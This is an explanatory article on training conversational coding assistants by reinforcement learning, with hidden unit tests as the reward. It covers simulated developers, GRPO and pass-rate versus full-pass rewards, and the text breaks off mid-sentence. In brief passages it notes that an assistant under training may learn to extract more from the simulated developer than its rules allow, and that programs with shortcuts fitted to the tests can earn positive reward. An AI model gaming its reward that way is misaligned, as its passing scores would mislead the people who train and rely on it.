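# Unit tests as the final reward for training conversational coding assistants

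## The training setup in outline

A conversational coding assistant is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Those descriptions often leave things out. Someone who asks for a function that computes late fees may have an upper limit in mind but not mention it, and an assistant that doesn't ask will write code without the limit. Reinforcement learning can train the asking and the coding together. It gives the model's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

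During training, a second language model, the simulated developer, plays the person who wants the program. It opens with a vague request and answers the assistant's questions. The conversation ends when the assistant submits its code, which a computer then runs against unit tests the assistant has never seen. The test result is the final and only reward, so the assistant's individual questions are not scored. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, a collection of tasks that includes programming tasks of this kind. Each programming task allows at most ten rounds of dialogue and has ten hidden tests.

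The method grew out of work on problems whose text already contains everything the programmer needs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a test set of 164 such problems, each with a written explanation of the function and an average of about eight unit tests. *CodeRL* (2022) turned test results into a reward for training on fully described problems, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did the same with competition problems. The conversational version gives part of the explanation only to the simulated developer.

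### Tests and the reference program

A unit test runs one small piece of a program, often a single function, and compares its output with the expected output. According to the manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, a test case "checks for a specific response to a particular set of inputs". A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a test runner runs them and reports which ones passed.

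Take a small invented task. The developer's request is one line:

`late_fee(days_late, balance): charge 1% of the balance per day late`

One unit test for this function could be:

```python
def test_ten_days_late(self):
    self.assertEqual(late_fee(10, 200), 20)
```

One percent of 200 is 2, so ten late days add up to 20. The test passes if the submitted function returns 20 and fails if it returns anything else or crashes.

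The developer also wants three things that the request leaves out:

- (A) no fee when the invoice is at most three days late;
- (B) a cap of 50 on the fee;
- (C) a fee of zero on a negative balance, which arises when a customer has overpaid.

The finished code that does all of this is the reference program:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, balance):
    if days_late <= 3 or balance < 0:
        return 0
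    return min(balance * days_late / 100, 50)
```

From the fourth day on, every late day counts, the first three included.

The assistant never sees this program. In the older, conventional training that *CodeRL* describes, a model is shown the reference program and learns to reproduce it token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Tests instead check how the code behaves, so a correct function can pass even if it shares hardly a line with the reference program. They can also catch an almost identical copy that charges a fee on the third day because `<=` was changed to `<`. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends running the code as the main source of reward for code generation wherever tests exist, with textual similarity as a supplement at most.

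Ten hidden tests score the submitted `late_fee`, and they cover the job very unevenly:

| What the tests check | Number of tests | Example call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 6 | `late_fee(10, 200)` | 20 |
| A: no fee up to three days late | 3 | `late_fee(2, 200)` | 0 |
| B: cap of 50 | 1 | `late_fee(30, 1000)` | 50 |
| C: zero fee on a negative balance | 0 | none | none |

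No test covers a negative balance, so code can pass all ten and still compute a fee of −20 for a customer who has overpaid by 200.

The tests have to stay hidden from the assistant because they contain answers. An assistant that could read the expected result of `late_fee(30, 1000)` would know about the cap without asking. Fully stated problems often include a few example tests, which do no harm because the description already contains the requirements. When the assistant has to find out what the user wants, even one example test can reveal a requirement it was supposed to ask about.

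### One conversation

A rollout is one complete sampled conversation, including the code at its end. One rollout for `late_fee` might run as follows. The simulated developer sends the one-line request. The assistant asks whether there is a grace period before the fee starts. The simulated developer has the reference program in front of it and replies that there is no fee up to three days late, and that after that every day counts. The assistant then asks whether `days_late` is always a whole number, and the answer is yes. At that point the assistant submits:

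```python
def late_fee(days_late, balance):
    if days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return balance * days_late / 100
```

In Zhou and colleagues' programming tasks, the assistant marks its last message with a fixed phrase, and the text after that phrase counts as its submission. The simulated developer gives brief explanations in plain language and writes no code, so the assistant cannot simply ask for the solution.

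The test runner then runs the ten tests. The six ordinary tests and the three grace-period tests pass, but the cap test fails because `late_fee(30, 1000)` returns 300. The reward is 0.9 if it is the fraction of tests passed, and 0 if every test must pass.

Asking about the grace period let the assistant write code that passed three more tests. The question about whole numbers didn't affect the score, because the code would have been the same without it. If the assistant had asked about an upper limit, the code would also have passed the tenth test. A question about negative balances would have improved the program without changing the score.

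### Who knows what

Formally, this setup is a cooperative game with hidden information. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general form, in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff. That payoff depends on information, written $\theta$, that only the human knows. Because the payoff is shared, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, without a separate bonus for either.

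Zhou and colleagues model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. Each episode starts by drawing an instruction and a hidden item that stays fixed until the end. In the coding version, the hidden item is the reference program, which spells out what the developer wants ($\theta$). The assistant sees only the request and the dialogue so far, while the simulated developer also sees the reference program. The tests run once, after the last message.

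Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game always has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about $\theta$. For `late_fee`, that belief starts out wide. The request fits eight different programs if we count only whether A, B and C apply, and far more if the length of the grace period and the size of the cap are also open. A useful question reduces the number of candidates. A language model works from the transcript and keeps no explicit list of candidate programs, so training has to get it to ask the questions that would narrow such a list.

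The coding version departs from the original game in who gets to adapt. The human in the 2016 game is a player who can choose to teach well, whereas the simulated developer is a fixed part of the environment, and training changes only the assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same simplification for assistants built on language models. Its reward has two parts:

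$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}})$$

$G$ is the value of the final result $s$ to a user with intent $\theta$, and it arrives only when the interaction ends. $C$ is the burden of what the two sides do along the way, such as the effort of answering questions. The programming reward in ColBench includes $G$ but not $C$, so a question uses up one of ten rounds but carries no other penalty.

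The payoff also reflects $\theta$ only in part. In the 2016 game, the machine's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward, whereas in the coding version it comes from ten tests that only sample what the reference program does. Requirement C is part of $\theta$ but does not affect the payoff.

Scoring the end of the conversation rather than each message means the model can be rewarded for asking useful questions. In the common alternative, people rate single replies and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this objective discourages clarifying questions. In the example, the message about grace periods contains no code, so it looks like a poor reply to somebody who asked for code, and its value becomes clear only when the tests run.

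### From test results to a changed model

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Five runs on the same request therefore give five different conversations. In one, the assistant asks about a grace period, and in another it writes the code straight away. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities, to make the tokens in good rollouts more probable and the tokens in bad ones less probable.

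"Good" needs a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the standard from the model's own other attempts. For each task the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts (the letter now stands for a number), scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

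A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are. A positive advantage means the rollout did better than the model usually does on this task, and a negative one means it did worse. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO, an older algorithm, trains to predict rewards. That network is typically about as large as the model itself.

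Suppose that one rollout out of five passes every test and gets a reward of 1, while the other four get 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the success has an advantage of +2 and each failure has −0.5. With four successes and one failure, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. In both cases, the advantage is larger in magnitude for the rarer outcome. The absolute size of the rewards doesn't matter. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a difference of one test within a group can move the model as much as a difference of ten.

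If all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the signal vanishes, as *RePO* (2025) points out. This happens especially on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for the model. In conversations, it can also happen when every rollout omits the same question. If none of the five rollouts asks about the cap, all five will probably fail the cap test. If only a perfect score earns a reward, all five then get zero, and the update does nothing to encourage the model to ask about the cap.

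With the advantages in hand, the trainer moves the parameters $\phi$ in a direction proportional to

$$\sum_k A_i \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_{i,k} \mid \text{everything before } y_{i,k})$$

averaged over the rollouts. Here $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of rollout $i$, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model gives it. The gradient $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi$ is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the model along it and a negative one moves it the opposite way. GRPO also has two brakes. Clipping removes the gain from pushing a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a stored earlier copy of itself.

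Zhou and colleagues used a different algorithm and trained on recorded conversations. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, started from GRPO and sampled new conversations with a simulated user, on ColBench among other tasks. They drew five rollouts per task, while *DeepSeek-R1* drew 16 per question and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64. Each sample takes more computation in this setting because every round needs a reply from a second model. Their version of the formula includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, and a mask limits the update to the assistant's own tokens. The simulated user's answers stay in the transcript as context, but the assistant does not learn to imitate them.

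In the basic form of GRPO, all of the assistant's tokens in a rollout get the same advantage. In the `late_fee` conversation, this includes the tokens in both questions and in the code at the end. If that rollout earns a reward above its group's average, the question about whole numbers becomes more probable along with the question about the grace period.

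## Building the task and the simulated developer

This kind of training uses thousands of tasks like `late_fee`. A language model can write the tasks and their tests from scratch, or researchers can take a problem report from a real software project and hide most of it from the assistant.

### Inventing a program and its tests

Zhou and colleagues generated ColBench's programming tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each task, the model wrote a Python function of up to 50 lines, a high-level description of the function, and ten unit tests. The researchers ran every function against its tests and kept the task only if the function passed. This left 10,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing. They inspected only the test tasks used for the published scores by hand, so no person checked the tasks used for training rewards.

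The filter takes little compute and catches one serious fault, a test that contradicts the reference program. Suppose the model writes `late_fee` with a three-day grace period but also writes a test that expects `late_fee(3, 200)` to return 6. The function returns 0, so the test fails and the filter discards the task. If the task stayed, an assistant that asked all the right questions would lose a point for failing a test that the reference program also fails.

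A task also passes the check when its function and tests share a mistake. If the model forgot about overpaid accounts, the function might return −20 for `late_fee(10, -200)`, and a test might expect −20. The task is still valid because the reference program defines what the simulated developer wants, so the model's mistake becomes a requirement. An assistant that sensibly returns zero without asking fails that test. Tasks whose ten tests leave some requirements unchecked also pass, as do tasks whose description contradicts the function, since the check doesn't use the description.

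A ColBench description is a high-level summary that happens to leave out some requirements. No one chooses which ones, so one task may omit five important details and another hardly any.

The rules of the conversation then limit how much of the missing detail the assistant can get. The simulated developer has to answer briefly and without code, because describing every branch of a 50-line function in one reply would leave the assistant nothing to find out. But these rules are only instructions to a language model, and an assistant under training may learn to get more out of it than they allow. The limit of ten rounds leaves enough time to ask about all three hidden requirements of `late_fee`, with rounds to spare, but for a function with a dozen branches the assistant has to choose which ones to ask about.

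### Hiding most of a real issue

SWE-bench is a widely used set of coding problems built from issues, the posts in which programmers report bugs and request features on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue from one of 12 Python repositories with the code change that resolved it and unit tests for that change. The assistant has to edit an existing codebase instead of writing one function, and it can't see the tests.

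*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an OpenAI annotation project that rated 76% of these issues as at least somewhat underspecified, and 39% as too vague to tell what a successful solution would look like. The vague ones make poor practice material for an assistant that should ask questions, because the missing information isn't written down anywhere and a simulated developer would have nothing to answer from. Builders therefore start with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that annotators judged clear enough to solve, and make those issues vague.

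Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used GPT-4o for this. They prompted it to write a summary that would let a coding assistant understand the general problem but not solve it. On average, the summary keeps about 18% of the full issue's words, and for the median issue it keeps only 3% of the named entities. The assistant gets the summary, and a second copy of GPT-4o, which has the full issue, answers the assistant's questions.

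Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared their summaries with issues that real people had left vague. The real ones contained more code snippets, error messages, file references and steps for reproducing the problem, as well as more half-finished sentences. One vague issue about the web framework Django names a command, a flag and two functions. Others have as little detail as the summaries, such as a request for "ASCII printing for Singularity Function" in the mathematics library SymPy. A real developer may paste an error message but forget to say what should happen instead, whereas a summary may leave out the error message. An assistant trained on such summaries therefore gets a lot of practice asking for details that many real developers volunteer.

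To make their vague requests, King and Flanigan have a language model rephrase the issue's title as the opening line of a chat, then read the full issue and remove any detail that would let the assistant skip the conversation. A person checks the result. Only 13% of the 500 requests needed changes, all minor, and King and Flanigan suggest that the process could run without this check for training.

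Two projects have used real issues for training, both drawing on a separate collection called SWE-Gym. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a pipeline in which DeepSeek-V3 removes information from an issue, lists what is now missing and turns each gap into a clarifying question. A last step discards questions that mention anything found only in the full issue. This filter matters because the model has seen the full issue and would otherwise write questions that nobody who had seen only the vague version could have thought of. The pipeline yielded 3,000 examples for imitation and 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning.

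*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) pairs vague versions of the issues with a simulated user played by GPT-5-Nano. To save computation, most of its training on software covers only the step of finding the functions that need changing, and the assistant is scored by how well its list overlaps with the correct one. *Asking What Matters* rewards the questions themselves according to a rubric. Neither project gets its main training signal from hidden tests run on finished code, partly because running those tests on real repositories takes so much computation. A ColBench function needs little more than a Python interpreter, while a real repository has to run in a container with all its dependencies, once for every rollout.

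### What the simulated developer knows

The information given to the simulated developer determines which questions are worth asking. Suppose `late_fee` had come from a real issue: "An invoice for 1000 that was 30 days late got a fee of 300. Fees should stop at 50, and we promised customers three days' grace." The issue includes the grace period and the cap but not the rule for negative balances. Here is how two questions would fare if the developer had different sources of knowledge.

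| What the simulated developer sees | "Is there an upper limit?" | "What about a negative balance?" | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 50 | The fee is zero | The solution, put into words |
| Full issue text | 50 | Doesn't know | A fix that the reporter proposed |
| Hidden tests | Probably 50, judging by one example | Doesn't know | The expected results |
| Issue text and the assistant's code | 50 | Doesn't know | The limit, unasked, once the code lacks it |

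The reference program determines the answer to every question about behaviour, including questions its owner never considered. For example, it returns 7 for an invoice three and a half days late on a balance of 200. A real developer might say that `days_late` is always a whole number, or that the case had never come up. The simulated developer in ColBench can always work out an answer, so the assistant trains with someone who never has to say "I hadn't thought about that". But you can't tell from the code why the cap is 50, or whether it should rise with inflation.

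The reference program is also the solution, so a simulated developer who has it can leak it. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) accepts this risk on purpose. It gives its simulated user, who comments on code the assistant has already written, the full question and a correct solution, because a language model without them gives worse feedback than an expert would. The user's prompt forbids leaking the exact solution but still permits a comment such as "large balances give fees that are too high", which reveals a requirement the assistant never asked about.

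King and Flanigan give their simulated developer the full issue text but no solutions or tests. They also leave out other programmers' comments on the issue, since a comment can contain the fix. The developer can therefore answer only from what the issue's writer included. They prompt it to say it doesn't know when the issue doesn't cover a question, and never to volunteer details. If the assistant asks for an error trace and the issue contains one, the developer pastes the whole trace, as a human developer would.

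Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave their simulated developer more information, including the discussion among the project's programmers and a list of the files that need editing. They included the file list to see which models would ask for it. DeepSeek-V2, an older model, solved 13.2% of the issues where it obtained the file locations and 4.6% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% with the locations and 37.9% without. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4 gained less (67.2% against 60.8%), and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations than without.

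These gaps measure the value of the file list only roughly. Each model chose when to ask, so the two sets of issues may differ in difficulty, and Sonnet 3.5 got file locations on only 9% of issues. Still, leaving the file list in a training setup would be a poor choice. An assistant can find the right file by searching the codebase, and a person who reports a bug in somebody else's library often doesn't know where it is. If asking "which file should I change?" earns reward, the assistant learns to ask people who can't answer.

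**The hidden tests.** In an early version of the idea, the simulated developer had only the request and the tests to work from. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts several programs for a request and, if they behave differently, asks the user about the difference. The system involved no training. To evaluate it without hiring people for every run, Mu and colleagues had a language model answer the questions. Its prompt contained a few worked examples of questions answered from tests, and the correct test cases for the request, which they reasoned would show by example what the user wants.

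Examples don't fully determine a rule, however. In `late_fee`, a model that sees a fee of 50 for a balance of 1000 at 30 days could equally well infer a cap of 50 or a flat fee of 50 for large invoices. No test covers negative balances, so the model has no basis for answering questions about them. Its most helpful answer, one that gives a concrete number, may also reveal the exact result the test runner will check.

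Mu and colleagues also ran the system with ten human participants, each with at least three years of Python experience. The participants answered the system's questions about the 140 problems, out of 427, that it had flagged as ambiguous. The table shows the percentage of all the problems that GPT-4 then solved at the first attempt. The extended tests cover the same problems as the original set, but with about a hundred tests per problem instead of about three.

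| Source of the answers | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 70.96 | 51.52 |
| Human participants | 80.80 | 60.19 |
| Simulated answers | 78.69 | 58.47 |

The simulated answers came within about two points of the human ones. This supports the claim that a language model can infer requirements from a handful of tests nearly as well as a programmer can. It doesn't validate the simulated developer more broadly, because the participants also worked from the tests, and none of them had a program in mind that they wanted written. Participants saw only the original tests, yet their answers raised the score on the extended set by 8.7 points, nearly as much as the 9.8 points on the original set. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from passing along the expected results of the tests they had seen.

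**The assistant's workspace.** All the simulated developers described so far, except the one in *When Benchmarks Talk*, depend on what the assistant tells them about its code. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated developer can search and read files in the assistant's workspace, and it gets a snapshot of the changes whenever the assistant sends a message. It can't edit or run anything. It has the complete task description but doesn't know what the tests check.

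This developer handles questions differently from the one in ColBench. It opens with a vague request and answers early questions with something like "your call, check the repo". It says what it wants only once code appears, one correction at a time. In a task about carrying several data streams over one network connection, it approved the assistant's plan with a single correction, then asked, commit by commit, for particular configuration fields, six exact counters and a different way of opening a stream. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this behaviour on recorded sessions of people using coding assistants, so it may well be more lifelike than that of ColBench's developer.

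This simulated developer has a drawback for training an assistant to ask good questions. The developer volunteers what's missing, so the assistant can skip the question, submit a wrong draft, wait for the correction and still get the same final reward. Workspace access also gives the simulated developer an advantage, so *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which compares several simulated users of coding assistants, switched it off for the *SWE-INTERACT* prompt to keep the comparison fair.

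The effect of the developer's knowledge also depends on how it treats a long list of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tell the assistant to contact the developer no more than three times, which encourages it to pack many questions into one message. King and Flanigan's developer may ignore part of such a list, and the one in *SWE-INTERACT* picks one topic and leaves the rest. King and Flanigan describe a conversation in which GPT-5 sent a long list and got two answers. Its question about how to handle improper inputs went unanswered, and it never asked again. It wrote code that ignored such inputs, but the user wanted an error.

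### Checking the answers

A simulated developer that invents a requirement harms training more than one that stays silent, because the assistant then loses reward for following it. Simulated developers also drift from their role in less obvious ways, such as promising to run the tests later or approving a file they cannot open.

King and Flanigan added a revision step to catch this. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that plays the developer, drafts a reply and then checks it for eleven kinds of violation, including made-up facts, oversharing and pretending to have read code that isn't in the chat. If it finds one, it rewrites the reply before the assistant sees it. To measure the effect, human annotators read 120 sampled dialogues and judged whether each of the developer's replies was faithful to the issue, stuck to the developer's goal, and respected the limits of the setting, such as having no way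 to run code. The figures are the percentages of replies that met each criterion.

| | Faithful to the issue | Sticks to the goal | Respects the setting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, with revision | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Single replies, without | 97.8 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 84.1 |
| Whole dialogues, with revision | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Whole dialogues, without | 95.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 |

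The revision step raised the share of faultless dialogues from 82.5% to 97.5%. Even without revision, the simulated developer seldom misreported the issue. It more often lost track of its goal or claimed abilities it didn't have. About 16% of unrevised replies had a fault. Spread at random over dialogues of five replies each, these faults would have affected more than half of the dialogues, but they affected only 17.5%. Having the faults concentrated in a few conversations is probably better for training, since an automatic check has a good chance of spotting a conversation that is wrong in several places. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) includes such a check, a validator that assesses the quality and validity of each conversation and is separate from the evaluator that decides whether the assistant completed the task.

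These criteria catch false statements more easily than omissions. In the GPT-5 conversation, for example, the developer left questions unanswered without breaking any rule. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for omissions by having GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful conversations. About 12% of the labels were for a requirement the developer never mentioned. In one case, the developer asked for a function with two arguments, but the tests also called it with one. Raghavendra and colleagues attributed such failures to their simulator, not the assistant.

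How much the simulated developer reveals depends on which model plays it, even with the same instructions. When GPT-5.5 played the developer in place of Claude Opus 4.7, it inspected the workspace several times as often with most assistants and spread its requirements over more messages. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that this leads to better final code because the assistant ends up with the complete requirements, but their results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 22.7% of tasks solved to 30.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 14.7% to 20.0%, while two other assistants dropped slightly and one did not change. The largest of these changes was six tasks out of 75.

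A faithful simulated developer is of little use if the assistant can manage without it. GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the 500 problems in *Dialogue-SWEBench* when it ran in OpenHands, a standard framework for coding agents, where it rarely asked for information. It solved 54.2% with a prompt that encouraged questions, and 58.8% with King and Flanigan's own agent, which keeps a running list of details it has yet to find out. The prompts differ in more than how many questions they lead the assistant to ask, so King and Flanigan also ran a more direct test on 50 of the problems. They removed the developer after its opening request and answered any later message from the assistant by saying that the user was not available.

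| Model | Solved with the developer (%) | Solved after its removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 38 | 26 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42 | 32 |

Every model did worse alone. GPT-5-mini solved 14 fewer of the 50 problems, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. Devstral solved five fewer, which could be partly noise. King and Flanigan take the drop as confirmation that their tasks require conversation, and a fair share of them do. But GPT-5 kept about three quarters of its successes with only one vague sentence and the codebase. It could search the code and try to reproduce the bug. It may also have remembered some of the fixes, which have been public for years. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder fill gaps from its own knowledge on the same 500 problems.

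In an evaluation, such tasks only make the score less informative. In GRPO training, the model learns nothing about asking from them when every rollout passes, with or without questions. ColBench is less exposed to this problem because its assistant has no codebase to search and no old bug report to remember. The assistant can still guess. A model trained on a lot of billing code might cap late fees without being told to, though it would need luck to set the cap at 50.

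## Turning test results into a reward

When the tests have run, each rollout has ten results, but GRPO needs a single number. There are two common ways to get one. For submitted code $y$ and $K$ hidden tests, let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if the code passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The pass-rate reward is the average of these results, and the full-pass reward is their product:

$$R_{\text{rate}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{full}}(y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

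If one test out of ten fails, even at random, the pass-rate reward falls from 1 to 0.9. The full-pass reward falls from 1 to 0 because it is the product of the individual test results. Zhou and colleagues use the full-pass reward for the programming tasks in ColBench, giving 1 if the code passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant correctly codes whatever it finds out about `late_fee` and never guesses. Its rewards then depend only on whether it knows about the grace period (A) and the cap (B). Requirement C doesn't affect them because no test checks it.

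| What the assistant knows | Tests passed | Pass-rate reward | Full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only B | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only A | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

Let $a$ be 1 if the assistant knows A and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for B. The table then reduces to two formulas:

$$R_{\text{rate}} = 0.6 + 0.3a + 0.1b \qquad\qquad R_{\text{full}} = ab$$

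Under pass-rate reward, each answer adds a fixed amount. The grace period adds 0.3 because three tests involve it, and the cap adds 0.1 because one does. The grace period counts for three times as much because the model that wrote the tests happened to write more of them for it, not because it matters three times as much to the developer. Under full-pass reward, getting only one of the two answers earns nothing, and getting the second earns the full 1.

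The two rewards can also strengthen different habits. Suppose the assistant asks about the grace period in 50% of its rollouts and, independently, about the cap in 10%. Its average full-pass reward is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Asking about the cap in 20% of rollouts would double the average to 0.10, while asking about the grace period in 60% would raise it only to 0.06. The cap question adds more here because the assistant asks it less often. Under pass-rate reward, the same increase in cap questions would add only 0.01, while the increase in grace-period questions would add 0.03 because more tests depend on them.

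That favors full-pass reward, but the trainer can use this reward only when a sampled group contains a success, and here 19 out of 20 rollouts receive zero.

### Groups with equal rewards

A group whose rewards are all equal teaches the model nothing. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, work out how often this happens under full-pass reward. If each rollout succeeds with probability $q$, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability

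$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

With their groups of eight, the chance that every rollout gets the same reward is 43% for a task the model solves one time in ten, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. With groups of five, the chances rise to 59% and 77%, so about three quarters of the `late_fee` groups would provide no training signal. Under pass-rate reward, a `late_fee` group would provide no signal only if all five rollouts found out exactly the same things, which would happen less than 4% of the time.

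Silent groups may do some harm beyond wasting computation. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with and without these groups in the update. The model's score on a competition test rose steadily when they left the groups out, but fluctuated when they included them. They attribute the difference to the large number of zero-advantage samples, which dilutes the contribution of the others.

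On ColBench, Kong and colleagues measured how often all five rollouts for a task received the same reward early in training. This happened in 31.3% of groups for Qwen2.5-7B and 34.5% for Qwen3-4B. On τ²-Bench, a set of much longer customer-service tasks, the shares were 76.3% and 81.2%.

The shares of silent groups on ColBench are lower than expected with a full-pass reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B fully solved 14.0% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, the formula would give 47% silent groups, and differences in difficulty would raise that share. Either the reward gave partial credit or the model improved quickly during the period measured.

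Partial credit wouldn't remove all silent groups in ColBench either, because failed programs there usually pass far fewer than 6 out of 10 tests. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o, with dialogue, passed 54.6% of the tests on average and fully solved 40.4% of the tasks. The solved tasks account for 40.4 of those 54.6 points, which leaves 14.2 points spread over the 59.6% of tasks it failed. Its failed programs therefore passed only about 24% of their tests on average. Without dialogue, the same calculation gives 14%. Many of these programs probably passed no tests, and five programs that pass no tests get equal rewards under either formula.

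### The two rewards compared

Pass-rate reward gives the trainer more information, so one would expect it to train better models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* by changing only the reward. They used 3,521 problems for training and 403 for testing, drawn from two collections of competitive programming tasks, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Every prompt stated the whole problem, so the models had no need to ask questions.

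They trained three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, which reason at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. Each run lasted 768 update steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. For one model, they also repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

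The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages, averaged over the test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, full-pass | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, full-pass | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
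| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1 the two rewards are nearly tied, except for Qwen3-4B, where full-pass reward is ahead by about two points. At pass@16 full-pass reward is ahead in all four rows. Each of these gaps is small. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only after full-pass training and 8 only after pass-rate training, a difference that could easily be chance. But the table shows no sign of the benefit expected from the denser reward.

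The comparison also depends on how long training runs. With the first model under GRPO, pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training but later lost its lead. This may explain why Su and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their model scored 61.0 on a version of LiveCodeBench with pass-rate reward and 59.2 with full-pass reward, but they stopped training after 100 steps.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, ran a separate comparison with Qwen3-8B, which could revise its code up to three times after seeing test results. Full-pass reward left 60 to 70% of groups without a training signal, and pass-rate reward left far fewer. But the model trained on pass rates did worse on three of five test sets, including the hardest one, which came from the contest site Codeforces (29.4% against 31.6%). It did better on the other two by less than half a percentage point.

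### Why partial credit can point the wrong way

Li and colleagues first checked whether pass rates were more informative, since a program might tend to pass all of its tests or none. They were, as 77.5% of the groups whose rewards varied at all contained at least three different rewards. The problem therefore had to lie in what the model learned from these rewards.

To find out, they took an early checkpoint and collected 392 problems on which no rollout in the group had passed every test. Full-pass reward provides no training signal in these groups, so partial credit should help most there. For each problem, they got a correct program from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then applied one small GRPO update using the pass-rate rewards and measured how much more probable the correct program became. The change was close to zero. When they added a reworded correct program to the group and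 repeated the update, the probability rose noticeably.

Li and colleagues then applied the update for one rollout at a time. Within the same group, some updates made the correct program more probable and others made it less probable, so the effects largely cancelled out. They call this gradient conflict and attribute it to how pass rates rank programs. In one of their problems, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another took a sounder approach but had a logical error and scored lower. A pass-rate reward makes the first program more probable and the second less probable, although only the second could be fixed with a small repair.

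DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed programs into two categories: those close to a correct solution, and those with a different algorithm, a shortcut fitted to the tests, or a hopelessly long running time. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), at least one program in the second category had a positive advantage while one close to a solution had a negative one. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, that figure fell to between 21 and 27%, depending on the instructions.

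The account explains why the extra signal is weak, but it fits the early lead less well, because if groups without a success contribute almost nothing, the lead must come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues suggest that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit while full successes are rare, which would fit the weaker early lead under RLOO. The probe could also miss progress towards other correct programs, because it measures movement towards only one, written by a different model.

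**Changing the weights.** A natural repair is to pay more for hard tests:

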